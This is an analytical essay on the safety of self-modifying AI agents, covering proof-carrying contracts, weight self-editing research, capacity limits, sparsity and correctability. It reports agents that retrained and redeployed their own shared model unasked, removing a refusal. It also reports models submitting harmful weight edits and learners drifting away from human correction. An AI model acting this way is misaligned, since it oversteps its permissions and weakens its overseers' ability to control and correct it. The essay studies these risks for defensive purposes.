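*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each action an agent takes, but not a proof about the agent itself. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. It must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. The Airlock works out what needs proving from the information available to the agent, the contract and a formal description of the tool, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

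In their main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract limits total spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent's attempts turn out as follows:

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, before it has a rating | Rejected, because no qualifying rating is on record |
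| Book a hotel rated 8 for €900 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from a malicious email | Rejected, because the recipient isn't approved |
| Collect the agency's fee before the consulate grants the visa | Rejected, because the job isn't finished |

The Airlock rejects the calls involving the conflict of interest and the malicious email because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, not because it detects either problem. The agent can divide the money as it likes, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within €2,000, so the contract doesn't need a separate limit for each booking.

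Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one. A self-improving agent could therefore rewrite its prompts and code between calls without weakening the guarantee. The Löbian obstacle wouldn't arise, because the Airlock checks every proof itself. But the agent would have to stay inside the Airlock, and the guarantee still depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's other software and the accuracy of the tool descriptions. If a booking tool can charge a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget with a valid proof.

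### Proving the wrong thing

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification, and specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting function must return a list in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the programmer must also require the result to contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody can write down a complete list of conditions for a good bug fix or a helpful answer.

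In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people will be able to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves only if those systems have to prove that they meet human specifications. A powerful AI could write both the code and the proof, and people could trust the result without trusting the AI, because even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. They wanted to extend this approach to hardware that would run only code with a suitable proof, and to devices in the physical world.

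Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and applying them to the world requires an accurate model of it. To prove that a DNA synthesizer will never produce anything harmful, for example, someone would need a model that predicts how any DNA sequence could affect people, which biology doesn't have. Even with such a model, people would have to measure actual conditions precisely enough and keep checking that nobody had tampered with the device. Dickson didn't expect advances in AI to remove these difficulties soon.

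Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is strongest for properties of software. Processors follow their specifications closely, so we can learn a lot about what will happen on a real machine from a proof that a program never writes outside its buffer. Proofs about files, permissions and network connections are similarly useful. Dickson's objection is much more serious for a property such as "harms nobody", because we lack the definition of harm and the model of the world that a proof would need.

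The travel contract contains both kinds of property. The spending limit can be checked by arithmetic if the records are accurate. Hotel quality is a matter of judgment, so the two parties choose a language model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's rating as correct. The proof then establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7. If misleading photographs inflate the rating, the family may still end up in a bad hotel even though every condition of the contract is satisfied.

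### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

For decades the best practical argument against requiring proofs was the labor of writing them. Necula and Lee wrote a loop invariant by hand, and Myreen wrote long proofs for two small JIT compilers. If every change to an agent required that much work from a specialist, self-improvement would hardly be worthwhile.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing this burden, since language models can now translate ordinary statements into formal ones and write the proofs. Their design depends on this ability, because an agent that makes 50 tool calls has to produce 50 proofs. Each proof is manageable because it covers only one call, and the agent can hand the work to a specialized prover. If the Airlock rejects a proof, the agent gets an error message and tries again, much as it would after a compiler error.

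Other results from 2026 suggest the same. Li and colleagues built self-modifying proof agents that more than tripled their success rate in Lean without any change to the underlying model. Eisenach and colleagues included theorems about L3M's own permission checks in a working agent harness. These results don't give a price per proof, and solving competition problems differs from proving properties of large programs, where much of the work is formally describing the code and its environment.

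Making proofs easier to produce makes it more realistic to require one for every change to an agent's permissions, file access or network use. It helps less with getting the specification right. A proof checker catches a language model's mistakes in a proof, so operators can let the model try as many times as needed. But if the model mistranslates "spend at most €2,000" as a limit on each booking, the checker will accept correct proofs of the wrong statement. Somebody who understands what the family wanted still has to read the formal specification.

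## Changes to an agent's weights

Weights are the hardest part of an agent to check, even though the program that uses them is short and an update leaves it alone. One step of a simple neural network looks like this in Python, where `@` multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers:

```
def layer(x, W1, W2):
    hidden = W1 @ x
    hidden = np.maximum(hidden, 0)    # negative numbers become 0
    return x + W2 @ hidden
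```

A language model alternates dozens of steps like this one with steps that combine information from different words. Nearly all the behavior comes from the data, as with the ten-line interpreter and its rule table. But a person could read the condition and action in a row of that table, whereas an entry in `W1` is just a number such as 0.0173.

Comparing the old weights with the new ones doesn't help much in working out how the agent's behavior has changed. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies by 3. A network that uses 6 and 1 instead of 2 and 3 gives the same answer to every input, although both weights are different. A change to a tiny share of the weights can also ruin a model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) replaced eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-weight model with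 strong noise, and the model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 58.5% to zero.

Limits on what an agent can reach still hold after its weights change, just as they do after its prompt changes, but operators have to retest which of the permitted actions the model chooses.

### SEAL and self-written training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own retraining. To learn the facts in a passage, it goes through these steps:

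1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. From a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 and closed in 1995, it might infer that the bridge was in use for 63 years.
2. An ordinary training program adjusts the model's weights to fit the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. An outer loop compares several self-edits for the same passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

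The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after training with SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits also worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

In another experiment, the model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It wrote each self-edit by choosing from a fixed menu which rotations, reflections or other variations of the examples to train on, how fast to learn, and how many times to go through the data. After practice on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer. Without that practice, only eight of 40 did. The researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right training, and a configuration designed by people still did better.

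In both experiments, a checker can read everything the model writes, and with the menu the checker can also confirm that every choice is within set limits. Neither check shows what the model will do after training on the result.

SEAL also limits how much an update can change. It leaves the original weights alone and trains two narrow matrices, called a low-rank adapter, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of width 16 has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Small adapters can still change behavior a great deal, but operators can undo the update by removing the adapter.

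### Forgetting earlier lessons

When SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store many things, so training that improves one answer can damage others. Adding a function to a program's code seldom has this effect, because the existing functions don't change.

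*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much each self-edit makes the model forget, and rejects or scales down edits that cause too much forgetting. Another remedy is replay, which mixes material from earlier tasks into the new training data. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) tests a version in which a frozen copy of the old model generates questions and answers for the new one to train on. In experiments with models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, replay reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

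The same experiments showed that an average score can hide forgetting. If a model gains ten points on one task and loses ten on another, the average stays the same. A gate therefore has to test each ability that operators want to keep, including refusing dangerous requests, and it can't protect abilities it doesn't test.

### Models that edit their weights directly

Fan and colleagues let models change their own weights without training. A model received its graded answers to practice problems and could write Python code that read and altered the weights. It could also test whether the edited version did better. The software blocked training methods and some edits, including any change to the output layer, so that every new value came from the model's own reasoning.

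The 27-billion-weight model noticed that many of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. In one case, it repeated a single sentence 549 times. In a session whose edit it kept, it compared its internal states during answers that finished and answers that didn't, and found a direction *u* in which they differed. It then changed two matrices *W* in one early layer as follows:

*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

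This change weakens the output of the matrix *W* in the direction *u* by 5% and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. If *u* pointed along the first coordinate, the first row of *W* would shrink by 5% and the other rows would stay the same. On 490 new math problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In eight later sessions, the software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It added 0.5 throughout the network to a setting that helps control how long certain layers retain earlier text.

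A person can describe this edit in one line, but nobody could have predicted from that line that the model would stop repeating itself. The line also does not show whether the model has become more willing to follow malicious instructions. Restricting edits to short formulas would make them easy to read and undo, but it would not make their effects easy to evaluate.

The same model also tried to repair the copy damaged by noise. It found the faulty matrix, where one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values, but it also unnecessarily capped values in 19 other matrices. The repaired copy scored 33.0%, but capping the faulty matrix alone would have brought it to 55.0%. The model tested its repair against the damaged copy, so the repair came out ahead even though it was much worse than a simpler edit.

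Smaller models in the same family did far worse. Those with 4 and 9 billion weights tried adding random noise to their own weights, and the larger one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A very simple external check would have rejected that edit, but the model made the final decision.

### The maintenance agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes agents that retrained their own model without being asked to. Irregular used instances of the same open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

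The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. The model had never seen kelp, and the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new version.

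The agent concluded that the model was at fault, trained it on kelp, and installed the result. Because the agent ran on the same weights, this also replaced the model that future instances of the agent would use. Retraining the model was a reasonable way to fix the queries, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent wanted to change itself.

Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole process. Index registers had an effect similar to that of an easier fix, because they gave programmers a better way to step through data than rewriting instructions. Operators may be able to prevent some unwanted retraining by giving agents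 a good place to put corrections, such as a file of examples that the application reads.

Irregular also showed that such retraining can do lasting harm. A retrained model could memorize confidential data and repeat it even when it could no longer read the original, so deleting a confidential file or revoking an agent's access to it doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. In another experiment, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every application and agent that used the shared weights.

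Irregular recommends that operators control whether an agent may change the model and how they evaluate and approve the result. It points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate, while doing both produces a change that nobody separately authorized. L3M's version of write-xor-execute would fit this case well because one agent could train a candidate model, but only a person or a separate process could install it. Giving the coding agent its own copy of the model would also prevent a repair to the application from changing the agent.

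### A limit on capacity

Some researchers have looked for a restriction on weight changes that is backed by a theorem. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider all the predictors (rules that give an answer for every input) that an agent could become. They ask when a good score on a sample of examples guarantees good performance on new examples from the same source.

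The answer depends on the capacity of this reachable family. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a matching rule for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For instance, rules of the form "yes if the number is above *t*" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single number, one value of *t* gives yes and another gives no. But for two different numbers, such as 3 and 5, no value of *t* gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger.

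Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every possible source of data still holds after self-modification if and only if the family of predictors the agent can reach has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent isn't enough. An agent might consider only one predictor at a time, so that each version has a capacity of zero, and still be able to reach any predictor eventually.

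The number of examples required is roughly

(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where *d* is the capacity, ε is the permitted gap between performance on the sample and in general, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Leaving out constant factors, a 5% chance of failure gives:

| Capacity *d* | Examples for a gap of 10 points | Examples for a gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,300 | 1.03 million |
| 1,000 | 100,300 | 10.03 million |
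| 10,000 | 1,000,300 | 100.03 million |

A small menu of changes needs far fewer examples. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, a family of *N* rules has a capacity of at most log₂ *N*, because *k* examples have 2^*k* possible patterns of answers and each pattern needs its own rule. The coding agent with six settings could have one million configurations, so its capacity on these tasks is at most 19. By the same formula, about 2,200 examples would be enough for a gap of 10 points.

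The formula is almost useless for a large neural network. A model with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(432 billion) possible settings, so its capacity stays bounded however often it retrains, and the theorem's condition holds automatically. But the bound is so large that the formula could require as many as 43 trillion examples. Large networks often perform well on new data after training on far fewer examples than such formulas require, so a designer could reasonably object that capacity is the wrong thing to limit.

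Wang and colleagues accept that large networks often generalize well, and attribute this to training methods and the structure of real data. But they argue that a fixed large network differs from an agent that can keep enlarging itself whenever a change helps on the examples at hand, because no general guarantee covers the end result. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but it applies mainly to agents that change their architecture as well as their weights. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes such an agent, which alters a network's design, data and training objective while the network is still learning. The proof that an agent would grow without limit also assumes that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake.

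They also propose a rule with two gates. A change must keep the agent within a family of limited capacity fixed in advance, and it must improve the score on separate validation examples by more than 2ε + τ. The 2ε allows for sampling error in both scores, and τ is the real improvement that remains. If ε is 3 points and τ is 1, the score must rise by more than 7 points, so even the best edit by Fan and colleagues' model would fail. For a family of capacity 100, an ε of 3 points would require about 114,000 validation examples.

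In return, the guarantee covers every predictor in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation examples for any number of proposals without having to allow a smaller chance of error for each one. Each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If τ is one percentage point, an agent that starts with a 30% error rate, in a family whose best predictor has a 10% error rate, can make at most 20 changes.

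The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that the agent can't edit the gates. It also concerns average accuracy, which is different from analyzability. A model with very low capacity could be reliably harmful, and a capacity limit would only make its error rate easier to estimate.

### Networks with most connections removed

Another restriction aims to make the weights readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron connects to thousands of others. When neurons have only a few connections each, they are more likely to do one recognizable job, and a person can trace how they work together.

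For example, one of their models had to finish a piece of Python code by closing a string with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The researchers found a small circuit that did this. Its early part detected quotation marks and distinguished the two types, and a later part located the opening mark and copied its type to the end. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without the circuit.

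On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But in a network of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero made the model less capable. Larger networks improved this tradeoff, though the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

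Weight sparsity is the closest counterpart to structured programming among the restrictions on weights, because it limits the form of the network so that people can follow what it does. A checker can easily count the zeros after each update, but finding and understanding the circuits again is harder, and a small circuit that handles quotation marks is much simpler than one that decides whether to delete a file. Sparsity also has far greater drawbacks than giving up GOTO, which seldom did more than add a few lines of code or slow a program slightly.

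### Frozen models and changes approved in advance

Regulators of safety-critical products have mostly avoided having to interpret a model's weights by controlling when the weights may change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that learn during development and then stay frozen in operation, but not systems that continue learning in flight. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground, but must show that the new version meets the requirements before aircraft use it.

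The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

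Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new types of scanner if, on a fixed set of test scans, the new version finds at least as many strokes as the old one and raises no more false alarms. Using the device to look for tumors would be outside the plan, so the manufacturer would need a new review.

Both approaches restrict the range of changes without making the weights more readable. They work best for a narrow task with known right answers. An operator could write a similar plan for the kelp application, with a list of permitted training data and a minimum score. Writing one for a general coding agent would be much harder, because the tests would have to cover everything that retraining might damage.

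A freeze on the weights is simple to enforce, since a checker only has to compare two files. But it prevents the agent from adding new knowledge to its model or correcting the model's bad habits. Agents with frozen models have still improved a lot by changing their harnesses, so this limitation may be acceptable for many uses.

### Staying open to correction

All these restrictions try to ensure that the next version of an agent behaves well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who proved the capacity theorem, have since argued in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a self-modifying agent must also remain teachable. They mean that people can still change its behavior broadly by giving it new information, constraints or goals.

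One example is a learner that responds both to rewards for doing its task and to corrections from people. If it changes its own learning rule so that corrections count for less and less, it may still do its job well and pass every safety test. The problem appears only when people want it to change. The learner need not be hostile for this to happen. Corrections sometimes reduce the reward, so a process that selects for reward may favor versions that respond less to corrections.

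Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on behavior are often the best immediate protection, but object that blocking an action now doesn't ensure that people can teach the agent a new rule later. They would reject any self-modification that reduces the effect of a standard set of corrections below a fixed minimum. They also suggest reserving part of the model's capacity, such as an adapter that only human corrections may train, so that ordinary self-improvement can't use it up. They acknowledge that this may reduce performance and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance.

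Their evidence is slight. In a small simulation, they trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same corrective training, the first improved by 0.50 percentage points on new examples and the second by 0.44. Results varied between runs by several times that difference. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that self-improving agents lose the ability to learn from correction.

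Operators can also keep the old weights, which is a better remedy than the argument implies. If a new version stops responding to correction, they can restore an earlier version that still does, provided they notice in time and the agent can't delete the backup. But they would need a test like the one Wang and colleagues propose to notice the change, since ordinary behavioral tests would miss it.

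If a model is easy to correct by retraining, an attacker or a careless agent could also retrain it in harmful ways. In Irregular's experiments, a little retraining was enough to remove a refusal. Such a model needs a separate control on who may train it. A reserved adapter could provide this control if its training program accepted only data that a person had approved and the agent could not rewrite that program.
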